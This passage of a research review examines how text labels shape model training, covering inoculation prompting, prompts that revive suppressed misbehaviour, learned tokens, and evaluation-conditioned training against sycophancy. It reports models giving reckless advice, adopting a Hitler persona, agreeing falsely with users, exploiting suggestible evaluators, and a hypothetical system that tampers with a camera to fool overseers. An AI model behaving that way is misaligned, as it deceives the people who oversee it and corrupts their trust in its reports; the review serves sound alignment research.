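| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51 | 37 |

Before the training on dangerous advice, all four prompts gave rates of bad behaviour between 0 and 2%, so the extra words didn't cause it by themselves. The model may have responded to their meaning, since a sandbox and a simulation are also places for safe testing. But the three prompts with extra words also share the phrase "in ... mode" with some of the training prompts, so a phrase such as "in holiday mode" would have been a useful control.

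English synonyms for the token often brought the misbehaviour back. Negations of the original prompt often did too, so the models did not reliably use what the whole sentence asserted. These models were trained by reinforcement learning, and they had suggested the synonyms. The strength of both effects varied widely between runs.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Jan Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in ordinary inoculation prompts. They trained GPT-4.1 on some answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, using the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". All tests used the answer format from those examples. Without a system prompt, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers, while most inoculated models never or almost never did. With the training prompt, the inoculated models did so nearly every time. The prompt "When roleplaying,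 be funny!" also brought the persona back in some models, in up to 90% of answers, but not in others. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought it back too, although it forbids what the training prompt requested.

The training prompt made a large difference. When it asked for the kind of answer a well-known 20th-century person might have given, the persona disappeared in every run and returned only under very similar prompts. This prompt describes the training answers more closely, which might be why fewer prompts brought the persona back, but a comparison of two training prompts is too small to establish that.

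The effect also depends on which model wrote the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for them. When the trained model later saw that prompt with other questions, it gave misaligned replies 21.6% of the time if Qwen3-32B had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself under the same prompt. In the second case, prompts with a similar form or the opposite meaning no longer produced any misaligned replies. This fits the idea that a prompt works better when it already explains the training answers, but the same change did not help Qwen3-32B.

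Riché and colleagues inoculated models with a prompt about a malicious, evil assistant, then tested whether four types of prompt revived the unwanted behaviour: a negation ("You are not a malicious, evil assistant"), a sentence with the same structure but a different topic ("You are a surprising, mysterious assistant"), a neutral remark that contained the word "evil" but had a different structure, and prompts related to the subject of the training data. Each type revived unwanted behaviour in some of their experiments. So a model can respond to a prompt's surface form or its topic, even when the literal meaning gives it no reason to.

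### Adding examples without the prompt

One way to narrow the trigger is to show the model what to do when the request is absent. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) call their version of this stratified inoculation prompting. They assume that a developer can find a few clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. In their main tests, 5% of the training examples were clean. The researchers repeated these examples until they made up a quarter of the training data, and gave them varied prompts: neutral instructions, unrelated statements and negations of the inoculation prompt. All other examples kept the inoculation prompt.

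Across six pairs of traits and several models, this greatly reduced the unwanted behaviour under prompts that didn't ask for it, including types of prompt not seen in training. It also preserved more of the wanted behaviour than ordinary inoculation. The benefits were smaller when the researchers repeated the clean examples just as often but kept the inoculation prompt on them, so part of the improvement came from pairing different prompts with different behaviour rather than from the extra good examples.

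These examples make it possible to distinguish a model that always misbehaves from one that misbehaves only on request. But an arbitrary code could mark the same distinction, so good results from the stratified method are weaker evidence that a model relies on the words' ordinary meaning. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also replaced up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, and the unwanted behaviour under that prompt fell roughly in proportion. We would expect the same with an arbitrary code, because a fully trained model reproduces the mixture of answers that goes with each label, whatever the label means.

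They also added a password to the inoculation prompt and trained the model to misbehave only when the password was correct. The model misbehaved much less when the password was wrong or altered. A model can therefore learn a fairly precise condition based on an arbitrary string if the training data contain enough contrasting cases.

In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes compared words with new tokens. They used the stratified method with three kinds of label: an English description, a new token that started as a copy of the word "thing", and a similar token that the model had first learned to associate with the unwanted behaviour. To teach the model this association, they trained only the numbers that represent the token, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the behaviour. They removed the new tokens before deployment so that users could not type them.

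When the training data contained reckless advice on sports or finance, the label used in training affected which prompts brought the reckless behaviour back. After training with the English description, either the description or a translation of it brought the behaviour back. After training with the untaught token, a typed string that looked like the token did so. After training with the taught token, none of 21 typed prompts raised the danger score by more than 0.02 above the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect of the translations is good evidence that the model had linked the behaviour to the description's meaning, because a translation preserves little of the original string. With the untaught token, which had no relevant meaning, the model responded to a string of similar form.

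The taught token did not fully contain the behaviour. Some typed prompts revived it on the medical data, and an automated search with access to the models' weights found strange-looking prompts that revived much of it in Gemma and some of it in OLMo. The method also failed for two other behaviours, agreeing with wrong answers and harassment. Africa and Holmes conclude that the token hides the behaviour rather than deleting it.

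### Inoculation without words

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and later remove. Riché and colleagues trained one adapter on the unwanted behaviour alone, then kept it attached and fixed while they trained a second on data with both wanted and unwanted behaviour. At deployment they removed the first adapter and kept the second. Like an inoculation prompt, the first adapter supplies the unwanted behaviour in advance, but it contains no text for the model to interpret.

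Two controls test whether the adapter's content matters or only its presence. An adapter with random weights of the same overall size gave about the same result as ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter trained on a different trait suppressed the unwanted behaviour in several experiments, but significantly less than the matching adapter did, and it also reduced the wanted behaviour. Irrelevant prompts have a similar effect, and Riché and colleagues suspect conditionalization here too.

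Adapters also worked where the model could not or would not act on a prompt. In one experiment, the training answers were in French and encoded with a cipher that the model had never learned. The goal was to teach it French without the cipher. An inoculation prompt did not stop the model from learning the cipher, but the adapter largely did. The same was true of hate speech, which the model refused to write on request. An accurate description of the behaviour is therefore not always enough. The prompt may need to elicit the behaviour, or at least give the model a way to connect it with the request during training.

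The plain adapter left no new triggers in the three experiments that checked for them, while prompts left many. Two complex versions of the adapter preserved more of the wanted behaviour but left some triggers. Across all nine experiments, the confidence intervals were too wide to show how much better adapters are than prompts.

### How much meaning and pattern each explain

Inoculation seems to be selective mostly because of what the prompt means. If the prompt worked only as a fixed string, that would not explain why the model keeps capitals but drops Spanish, or why it learns from restaurant reviews without relying on ambience. Bob's name and the quarantine token are especially convincing evidence, because the same text became effective only after the model had learned an association.

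Pattern explains a smaller share of the suppression itself, and that share varies widely. It can account for nearly all of the suppression in some style pairs and for none of it in the Spanish and capitals replication, so an average across experiments would be of little use to a developer. To find the share in a particular case, a developer needs to do a run with an irrelevant prompt of similar length and measure a wanted behaviour alongside the unwanted one.

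A prompt's wording and structure matter more after training, when a user's prompt resembles the training prompt the developer removed. A model can use the meaning of "malicious" to sort what it learns and still misbehave when told not to be malicious. Safety tests should therefore run the model both without a prompt and with negations of the training prompt, sentences with the same structure, and harmless prompts that share a few of its words.

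## Testing labels and combinations never seen in training

A developer who trains a model with labels can later make three kinds of request that the training data did not contain. The first combines familiar labels in a new way, such as "angry" with "travel" when all the angry training articles were about food or sport. The second, for numeric labels, uses a value outside the trained range. The third uses a word or description that never appeared as a label. Researchers often call success at any of these "generalization", but only the third kind requires knowledge that the training labels could not have supplied.

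### A grid with two empty cells

Suppose a developer trains a model on articles in three tones and on three topics, with separate labels for tone and topic. The training data cover seven of the nine combinations. The numbers below are average sentence lengths in words.

| | Food | Travel | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 22 | 24 | not trained |
| Friendly | 14 | 16 | 13 |
| Angry | 9 | not trained | 8 |

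The developer then asks for an angry article about travel. Friendly articles about travel average 2 more words per sentence than friendly articles about food. If the same difference holds for angry articles, the new article should average 9 + 2 = 11 words per sentence. By the same reasoning, a formal article about sport should average 22 − 1 = 21. A model that has learned the separate effect of each tone and topic can fill both empty cells.

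The calculation doesn't depend on the words. If the tones are A, B and C and the topics are 1, 2 and 3, the answer for C2 is still 11. But each tone and each topic needs its own code. If each cell had a single code instead, from K1 to K9, training would give the model no information about the two missing codes. An experiment that compares two-part word labels with one-part codes will therefore favour the words even if the model doesn't use their meaning.

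Training on fewer combinations gives a better test of whether a model uses the meaning of its labels. Suppose it is trained only on formal articles about food, friendly ones about travel and angry ones about sport. If these are labelled A1, B2 and C3, the data can't show whether A stands for formality or for food, because A always appears with 1. A request for A2 could then mean a formal article about travel or a friendly one about food. Labels made of words avoid this ambiguity if the model has already learned what the words mean, so better results with words than with two-part codes would be good evidence that it uses their meaning.

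### Writing text with new combinations

*Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods on reviews labelled for features such as sentiment, topic and tense. The four datasets had between 8 and 40 combinations of labels. The easiest test left one combination out of training. The hardest kept as few combinations as possible while still including every label, like the sparse grid. The table gives accuracy on trained and new combinations, averaged over the requested features.

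| Method | One combination missing (%) | As few combinations as possible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned prefixes, with no words | 83.8 → 80.4 | 79.9 → 57.6 |
| Prompts computed from the label words | 79.7 → 76.7 | 78.9 → 59.3 |
| LLaMA-2, with five examples in the prompt | 62.6 → 40.8 | 62.8 → 43.0 |
| ChatGPT, with five examples in the prompt | 56.6 → 49.2 | 56.6 → 49.5 |

With one combination missing from training, the wordless prefixes lost only 3.4 points, about as much as the prompts built from words. In the hardest test, the wordless prefixes lost 22.3 points and the word-based prompts lost 19.6. We would expect a small difference in this direction if meaning helps, but the two methods also differ in other ways. The two large language models received the labels as words and still did worse on new combinations, so meaningful labels are not enough to make a model combine them reliably.

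Zhong and colleagues added a step that trained the model on recombined labels from its training data. This improved accuracy on new label combinations in 94.4% of cases, by up to 3.64 points.

*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) compares learned tokens with written instructions in the same large language models. The researchers made one new token for each of 15 instructions, such as "answer in Spanish" or "use 10 to 50 words". They kept the model's weights fixed and trained each token until the model responded to it as it would to the instruction. They then trained a joining token, which goes between two others and means roughly "and", on pairs drawn from 11 of the 15 tokens. Pairs not seen in training included at least one of the other four. The table gives the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that met every requirement.

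| Prompt | Trained pairs (%) | New pairs (%) | New sets of three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 54.0 |
| Tokens side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 33.2 |
| Tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 47.1 |
| Tokens joined by the trained token | 90.9 | 76.9 | 59.5 |
| Trained tokens and written instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 62.9 |

The written instructions involved no training on any of the pairs, yet accuracy with them was still 19 points lower on the new pairs, so the new pairs were harder. For example, German capitalises all its nouns, which conflicts with a request for title case. A drop in accuracy on new combinations therefore doesn't always mean that the model failed to combine the labels.

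In this model, the tokens did better than written instructions on new combinations, but they were not opaque codes, because each started as the average of its instruction's word representations and was trained to imitate ten wordings of that instruction. The four behaviours left out of the joining token's training had trained tokens of their own, so the test only combined familiar meanings in new ways. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the tokens had no advantage over instructions on new pairs, scoring 67.0% against 67.8%, though using both raised the score to 76.3%.

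### Instructions and task codes for agents

Earlier work on agents, programs that act in an environment, seemed to show that language had a large advantage over codes. In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019), agents had to push coloured objects around a simulated scene until they matched a description. Some agents received each instruction in words, and others received it as a unique code. With few instructions, the codes worked at least as well as language. As the number of instructions grew, the agents with codes got worse and the agent with language improved. Many of the extra instructions were rewordings of the original 600, and each rewording had its own code, so the agents with codes had to learn separately that these instructions meant the same thing.

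Jiang and colleagues also trained agents without any instruction that had "red" in its first half, then tested them on those instructions. The agent that used language completed 20.1 instructions per episode in training and 8.1 in the test. An agent that used a compressed code completed 7.5 in training and 0.8 in the test, even though the code preserved the full sentence. An agent acting at random completed about 0.2.

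"Red" still appeared in the second half of the training instructions, so the test put a known word in a new position. The language agent's advantage shows that labels with reusable parts help. It is weak evidence about whether the agent uses the words' meanings, because an agent with no earlier knowledge of English should do just as well if every word is consistently replaced with a nonsense word.

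A model can also treat a whole sentence as one code. In *BabyAI++* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2020), agents crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which ended the episode or made movement harder. A text explained what each colour did, and the test included pairings of colour and effect absent from training. In the simplest task, one design used the text to rescale the agent's representation of the image. It had the highest success rate in training, 98.6%. In the test it fell to 85.5%, below the 93.7% of an agent given no text. Cao and colleagues suspect that it memorised whole sentences. A design that matched each sentence to places on the grid succeeded 97.5% of the time in training and 94.2% in the test.

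### Numbers outside the trained range

Suppose each training article has an "intensity" label between 40 and 100 and one exclamation mark for every 20 points of intensity. Two models could fit this data perfectly but behave differently when given an intensity of 0. One extends the pattern below 40 and writes no exclamation marks, while the other treats every value below 40 like 40 and writes two.

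If the model writes none, it has extended the trend, but it could do that without using the meaning of "intensity", just as it could if the label were "zorp = 70". It does need to use the order and spacing of the numbers, which unrelated codes would not have. Extrapolation can therefore depend on the meaning of the numbers without depending on the name of the scale.

A better test uses a scale on which the label's meaning and the training trend lead to different predictions. Suppose the label gives water's temperature in degrees Celsius, and training covers 20 to 80. At −10, a model that only continues the trend should describe very cold water, while a model that uses the label's meaning should describe ice. Harris and colleagues trained with a suggestibility number between 33% and 100% and tested values down to 0%, where the trend and the label's meaning predict much the same behaviour.

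### Descriptions of new classes

An ordinary classifier has a separate list of numbers for each class and can't recognise a class that was missing from training. Hanjie, Deshpande and Narasimhan (2022), in *Semantic Supervision*, instead computed those lists from written descriptions:

score of class k = g(d_k) · P f(x)

Here f(x) is a list of numbers representing the input x, and g(d_k) is a list representing the description of class k. P is a learned table of numbers that converts f(x) to the same length as g(d_k), and the dot combines the two lists into one score. To add a class, the user only has to supply its description.

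In one experiment, the model sorted news articles into 103 categories. To test the model on new categories, the researchers left 25 of them out of training. They trained it with one, five or ten descriptions of each category. The scores, out of 100, measure how highly the model ranked the correct categories.

| Descriptions per category in training | New description of a known category | New category |
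|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.3 | 35.6 |
| 5 | 81.9 | 49.3 |
| 10 | 90.5 | 50.5 |

A model trained with one description per category scored 96 when tested with the same descriptions, as high as an ordinary classifier, but only 38 with new descriptions of the same categories. It had apparently used each description mainly as an arbitrary code. Training with varied descriptions made this less useful, because the model had to rely on what the descriptions had in common.

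The researchers also measured how much earlier language training contributed. On new categories, the model scored 48.0 when the network that processed the descriptions was pre-trained and 37.4 when it started with random weights. Most of this gap probably reflects knowledge from outside the task. Even the network that started with random weights could learn words that recurred across descriptions, so a new category's description may partly recombine familiar words. Pre-training alone was not enough, because the model scored only 36.0 when the researchers kept the pre-trained network fixed.

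The method had limits when the whole task changed. After training on news articles, the model was 19.5% accurate at sorting online newsgroup posts into 20 classes, compared with 5% for always choosing the most common class.

### A label withheld from training

Whether a model can use a label left out of training depends partly on whether the label is the model's input or its output. In *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 Large on sixteen examples that omitted one of the labels. They compared direct models, which predict the label from the text, with channel models, which predict the text from each label.

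On film reviews with two labels, every trained direct method scored about 50% because it never predicted the label left out of training. This happened whether the researchers changed all the model's weights or only added a few learned vectors to the prompt. With the same kind of learned vectors, the channel model scored 85.5%. It had scored 77.1% before training and 85.8% in the main experiment, where the researchers did not deliberately remove a label.

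A direct model trained on only one label can minimise its loss by always predicting that label. A channel model is not trained to predict labels, so its training does not penalise the label missing from the training data, and what it learned about that label word in pre-training can still help it.

But the channel model might succeed without using those associations. Suppose "great" appears in training and "terrible" doesn't. If the model has learned that "great" goes with good reviews, it may give a bad review a higher probability after almost any other word than after "great". Replacing "terrible" with "purple" would show how much of the accuracy came from learning "great" alone.

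Condition labels for longer responses need a similar control. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* found that changing the prompt can by itself weaken trained behaviour. A model given a new label may therefore return to the way it wrote before the labelled training. If the new label is "unbiased", that writing could be mistaken for a correct response to the label.

New labels are most informative when they describe behaviour that differs from both the model's default and a blend of its trained responses. In the grid example, the developer could ask for a sarcastic article. If the model normally writes in a neutral tone, a sarcastic article would be much better evidence than a neutral one that it used the word. When the wanted behaviour is close to the default, the developer should also test the model with no label, with an irrelevant new label, and with a meaningful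 new label that should move the response in another direction.

### How a new token acquires a meaning

Hewitt and colleagues showed how a code can acquire a usable meaning by training new tokens for seven traits, including flattery, refusal, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. Each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, started as a copy of the embedding for a neutral word, either "accurate" or "single". Each trait had 2,100 training examples, which paired a response that had the trait with the model's default response. Training made the response with the trait more likely, relative both to the default response and to the original model.

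Training changed only the token's own numbers, so the model had to rely on its existing language skills to use the token. Unlike the quarantine token, which got its meaning from documents about it, these tokens got theirs only from examples of the behaviour.

The researchers measured how far each token moved the model from its default towards the training responses:

share of gap closed = (score with token − default score) / (training score − default score)

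The model's default answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the single-sentence token averaged 1.2. The token closed 98% of that gap, shortening answers to about two sentences. Across all seven traits, the tokens closed an average of 92% of the gap, although the token for long answers closed only 36%.

To test whether the model could describe the tokens, Hewitt and colleagues asked it twelve questions about each one. Gemini-2.5-Flash turned the answers into a written instruction, which replaced the token in the prompt. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, but some of the useful information may have come from the style of the answers rather than their content. For a token that made the model overuse the word "like", the researchers suspect that Gemini based its instruction on the repeated "like" in the answers.

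The model's one-word descriptions were less reliable. The "like" token had started as a copy of "single", and the synonyms the model gave for it included "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of these words closed more than 5% of the gap, so they seem to describe the token's starting point rather than the meaning it acquired in training.

The tokens could also work together. In one experiment, the researchers jointly trained three tokens, one each for short answers, answers with more numbers, and answers to which a stronger model assigned higher probability. The training data included every combination, so this did not test new ones. A better test used five tokens that were never paired with one another in training. After training with a single prompt wording, the tokens closed 101% of the gap when used alone in that wording, but 52% when used in pairs. Training with sixteen wordings,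 six of them negated, raised the result for pairs to 76%. Some of those wordings asked for an answer that was "both natural and" the new token, so the model had already been trained to combine the token with an ordinary word.

The negation results are harder to interpret. The model scored 76% on prompts that asked for an answer without the trait, even when training had included no negations. But a model that ignored the token completely would score 100%, because the score was 100 minus the share of the gap closed. Prompts that asked for one trait and not another are more informative, because ignoring both tokens would give an average of about 50%. The model scored 80% on these, so it must have treated the two tokens differently.

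A model can sometimes learn a new word from examples in the prompt, without a separate training run. When the researchers defined a word with ten examples, the four-billion-parameter Gemma model closed 46% of the gap on average over five traits, and Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 96%.

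## Judging alignment methods that describe a standard in words

Alignment methods try to make a model behave as its developers intend. Some train the model with a written standard, which developers hope it will apply to cases the training did not cover. Evaluation-conditioned training, which Harris and colleagues proposed in August 2026, relies on the wording more than most, because the standard that the developer names at deployment applied to no training example.

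### Describing the evaluator instead of improving it

Developers train chat models with feedback from human raters, automatic scores or other models, all of which make mistakes. Scattered mistakes may do little harm, because networks tend to learn simple patterns first and the intended behaviour may be the simplest pattern that roughly fits the feedback. Harris and colleagues cite experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers avoided some of the weaker model's errors. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If raters regularly reward answers that agree with them, agreeing is also a simple pattern that earns a lot of reward.

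In evaluation-conditioned training, every training prompt contains an evaluation label, which describes how the response will be judged. The developer uses several evaluators of different quality and labels each one truthfully. At deployment, the label describes a better evaluator than any used in training. The developer hopes the model will learn to flatter only suggestible raters, and will stop when the label describes a rater who can't be flattered.

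The forum post *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training* bases its case for the method on two premises: it is easier to describe an evaluation accurately than to build one that rewards exactly the right behaviour, and highly capable models already know enough to behave better than their feedback has taught them. The post also claims an advantage over inoculation prompting, because the developer only needs to know how the evaluation works to write an evaluation label, whereas inoculation prompting requires knowing in advance what the bad behaviour will be.

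One objection is that the labels will contain errors too, and the model will learn to exploit them. Harris and colleagues accept that this could happen, but expect the errors in a description of the feedback to be smaller than the errors in the feedback itself. This is plausible for flaws the developer knows about, such as a rater never checking sources, but less plausible for flaws the developer hasn't noticed and so can't describe.

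### The link to eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) also starts from the premise that a model contains knowledge that its feedback does not bring out. It describes an AI system that guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible plan, then choosing a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans tamper with the camera so that the video shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. The problem is how to get the system to report it.

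An obvious approach is to train the system to answer questions about simple cases, where people can check the answers. Two kinds of system would pass this training. A "direct translator" reports what the system represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after watching the video. They give the same answers whenever people are right, so the training data can't distinguish them. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest to solve this problem, which drew 197 proposals, and gives a counterexample to each of the main approaches.

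An evaluation label might make a human simulator, a model that reports what a human evaluator would believe, more honest. If the label describes an evaluator who has inspected the vault in person, the model should report the theft, because that evaluator would know about it. But everyone who judged the training answers could be fooled in some way. A model that took the labels literally would do as well in training as one that used them only to identify the real evaluators, and the two would differ only at deployment. The method therefore leaves the same kind of ambiguity, but in the labels, where the model's existing knowledge of the words might resolve it.

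### What the political experiment shows

Harris and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts, one progressive and one conservative, on the same subject, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the training responses. Under a progressive label, progressive prompts got strong responses and conservative prompts got weak ones, and under a conservative label this was reversed. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the responses with correct labels, shuffled labels or no labels, using five seeds for each. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether the models treated the two sides equally well in 1,350 new pairs.

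| Model | Even-handed pairs (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 49.8 | 3.8 |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4 | 3.5 |
| Correct labels, tested with "unbiased" | 64.8 | 0.5 |
| Before fine-tuning, tested with "unbiased" | 82.0 | 8.7 |

The two scores near 50% are about what a model would get if it picked a slant at random for each response. Half of its responses to each side would be strong, so both responses would be strong in a quarter of the pairs and both weak in another quarter, and half of the pairs would look even-handed. Training with correct labels raised the score by 15 points, a little under half of the 32 points it had fallen after fine-tuning on slanted text. Harris and colleagues treat the results as evidence of the effect's direction, not its precise size, because the judge and the writer of the training responses are closely related models.

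The models trained with shuffled labels had the same prompt format, so the extra text does not explain the gain. The match between labels and responses must have mattered, but four arbitrary codes could have matched the responses just as well.

The model might also have responded to any new label in the same way, either by blending the four trained styles or by returning to its original, more balanced behaviour. Such a return would be a form of conditionalization. The shuffled control can't rule it out, because a model trained on shuffled labels has no reason to make its slant depend on the label, so it would keep its slant when given a new label.

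The refusals are evidence against the simplest version of this second explanation. The original model refused more often than the model trained without labels, so a partial return to the original behaviour should have increased refusals. Instead, they almost disappeared. The model could still have recovered its balance while keeping a learned willingness to answer. The model was most even-handed under "unbiased", but this is less informative because all four trained labels call for a slant.

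*Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training* reports a smaller version of the experiment, with a three-billion-parameter Llama model and about 1,900 news articles. Average bias was 54% lower than in the model trained without labels and 42% lower than in the one trained with shuffled labels. Every training prompt asked for an "unbiased" article, even when the article that followed was strongly slanted. That could have taught the model to ignore the word, but a label describing an unbiased evaluator still reduced the slant. Either the model treated the word differently inside a label, or any new label would have had the same effect.

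One reader of the post commented that the method might only be recovering an ability that the fine-tuning had destroyed. The method's developers agreed that this was true of the experiment. They replied that nobody could demonstrate behaviour better than the available feedback, because measuring it would require better feedback. Experimenters therefore have to withhold good feedback they have. The reader also asked for a comparison with a model trained only on the least biased articles, to show whether labelling the data works better than discarding the worst of it. The developers promised this comparison for the next round, but the August paper doesn't include it.

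### What the arithmetic reward already teaches

In the second experiment, a user gives the model a one-digit addition problem and a proposed answer, which is wrong half the time. The model can reply only that the user is correct or incorrect. Harris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this task by reinforcement learning. The reward depends on a suggestibility score, s:

| User's answer | Reward for "correct" | Reward for "incorrect" |
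|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt gave it as a percentage:

label = 100 × s / 1.5

The labels in training ranged from 33% to 100%. At deployment the label was 0%, which stands for an evaluator who never rewards false agreement.

When the user is wrong, honesty gets a reward of 1 and agreement gets a reward of s. Honesty therefore gets the higher reward whenever s is below 1, which happens when the label is below about 67%. For example, s is 0.75 at 50% and 1.25 at 83%. Half of the trained labels are below 67%, so honesty already got the higher reward in about half of the training cases. Honesty is also the best response at 0%, so the model only has to continue a pattern it has already learned, and it could do that just as well if the label read "Zorp Level = 0%".

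The reward also explains why the other models didn't improve. The average value of s is 1, so when the user is wrong, a model that can't tell what s is gets the same average reward for honesty as for agreement. If it has any doubt about the sum, agreement has the higher average reward, because rejecting a right answer earns nothing.

| Model | False agreement (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 52.6 |
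| No labels | 47.9 | 51.5 |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| Correct labels, tested at 0% | 21.6 | 73.8 |

False agreement here seems to be a share of all answers, because the original model's false agreement and accuracy add up to 100%. Half of the proposed answers were wrong, so the original model accepted about 95% of the wrong ones, and the model with correct labels accepted about 43%.

Of the nine seeds in that average, six learned to follow the label and three stayed sycophantic. If the three stayed close to the original rate, false agreement in the other six averaged roughly 10%. Harris and colleagues gave no rewards in the held-out range during training, but they chose which version of each model to keep by testing it at a point in that range (s = 0.25, a label of about 17%). This favours versions that happen to extend the pattern well.

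In the forum version of this experiment, false agreement rose slightly as the label approached 0%. If the model had been guided by the ordinary meaning of "0% suggestibility", false agreement should have been lowest there. The developers suspect that the effect weakens as labels move further from the trained range, as we might expect if the model was extending a numerical trend. They also tried worded levels such as "high" and "medium", which worked fairly well but tended to generalize worse than percentages. That comparison changed the number of distinct labels as well as the wording, so it doesn't show what the words contributed.

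The model also agreed more with wrong answers when the label described a more suggestible evaluator. One commenter on the post worried that the method could make models better at exploiting weak evaluators. In this experiment, the reward does train the model to exploit them when the label is above 67%.

### The missing tests

The same commenter asked for a control that replaces the labels with random IDs, to show whether the model understands the language of the labels or only uses them to identify some hidden fact about the evaluator. The developers called the idea interesting and suggested describing the comparison as "arbitrary vs meaningful", but the August paper does not include this control.

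The table gives the results that each explanation predicts in the political experiment. "Gain" means the rise in even-handedness from about 50% to 65%.

| Test | Model uses the words' meaning | Model blends the trained styles | New label releases the original behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense label at deployment | Little or no gain | Full gain | Full gain |
| Codes in training, "unbiased" at deployment | Smaller gain | Full gain | Full gain |
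| "Strong" and "moderate" descriptions exchanged in training | Smaller gain, or even more slant | Full gain | Full gain |
| Paraphrase of "unbiased" at deployment | Full gain | Full gain | Full gain |
| Negated paraphrase at deployment | Little or no gain | Full gain | Full gain |

The nonsense label is the cheapest test, because it requires no new training, only a label such as "purple" with an equally irrelevant description.

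Replacing the descriptive labels with codes during training tests whether the wording of the old labels helps the model interpret the new label, "unbiased". Unlike codes, descriptions such as "strong progressive" show that this part of the prompt is about political slant. The result may not be clear-cut, since a model trained with codes could still obey "unbiased" as an ordinary instruction. Training a second group on codes and testing it with a new code would show how much of the gain occurs without descriptive labels.

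Exchanging "strong" and "moderate" is more revealing than exchanging the progressive and conservative descriptions, which leaves "unbiased" midway between them. With "strong" and "moderate" exchanged, the data would teach the model that milder descriptions go with stronger slants, and a model that continued this pattern would write its most slanted articles under the description "unbiased". The exchange would not affect a model that treats the descriptions as codes.

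Testing a paraphrase alone can't distinguish between the explanations, so the experimenter should also test a negated version, such as "does not treat all perspectives with equal rigour".

None of these tests distinguishes blending the trained styles from returning to the original behaviour. To tell them apart, the experimenter could add a harmless habit to every training response, such as a closing line with the date. The habit would persist if the model were blending the trained styles and disappear if it had returned to its original behaviour.

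For the arithmetic task, the experimenter could keep the numbers and replace "Suggestibility" with "Zorp". If the original word helps, fewer runs should learn to follow the label with "Zorp". A harder test would reverse the scale, so that the strictest evaluators are "100% suggestible". Training would then use labels from 0% to 67%, and deployment would use 100%. A model that only follows the numerical trend would do as well as it did on the original scale, while one that uses the word's meaning should learn more slowly and agree more often at 100%.

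Such comparisons would need many runs. With the spread that Harris and colleagues report, the difference between two groups of nine seeds has a standard error of

15.8 × √(2/9) ≈ 7.4

percentage points. A gap of 10 points between "Suggestibility" and "Zorp" could easily be due to chance.

### Whether the model would believe the label

A model may understand a label and still not believe it. If the label describes oversight that nobody could provide, a capable model might recognise this and keep writing for the kind of evaluator used in training. The forum post calls this "rolling to disbelieve".

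Harris and colleagues reply that a label can both point the model to what it knows about real evaluators and be a source of truth itself. The model benefits from learning as much as it can about the evaluator, so it should use all the available information, and rely more on what the label states where it lacks knowledge of real evaluators. They see no reason why a label that is a poor pointer should also be a poor source of truth, and they expect it to be a good one.

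This reply is convincing when the model has no other information about the evaluation, but weaker when the model has strong evidence against the label. Every training label is true, so training doesn't teach the model to choose between a label and conflicting prior knowledge. The model might then follow its prior knowledge, as many small models do when the labels in a prompt are flipped.

Neither experiment tests this, because both deployment labels are easy to believe. Readers who want both sides treated fairly are common, and any calculator has 0% suggestibility about addition. To test it, experimenters could train one copy of the model on documents reporting that progressive graders mark all the responses labelled "unbiased", and another copy on documents reporting that conservative graders do. If the label works mainly as a pointer, the two copies should slant their responses in opposite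 directions.

### Training on written specifications

Companies already train models on long written standards. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The developers put the relevant part of a safety specification in the prompt and collect responses whose reasoning refers to it. They then remove the specification from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the prompts and responses, so that it has to recall the rules. Next they apply reinforcement learning, using a reward model that is given the specification. In constitutional AI, an older method, the written principles only help to produce the training judgements and are never shown to the model being trained.

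OpenAI reports that the resulting model, o1, was better than GPT-4o and other models at refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, and that the training generalized well to unfamiliar safety scenarios. But these models differ in many ways besides the specification, and the announcement doesn't describe a run with a changed specification. The results could therefore come from the quality of the example answers. To test what the text contributes, an experimenter would have to change a rule in the specification but keep the training answers the same, then test the model on cases where the two versions of the rule require different responses.

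*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied training on documents about the constitution that Anthropic writes for its Claude models. According to a summary in a later paper, this training improved behaviour in agent tasks unlike those in training, and the effect could survive reinforcement learning. Examples that explained why a response was appropriate worked better than examples that only showed the right action. Comparing the explained examples with ones that give an equally fluent but wrong reason for the same action would show whether the reasons themselves helped.

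### When statements conflict with examples

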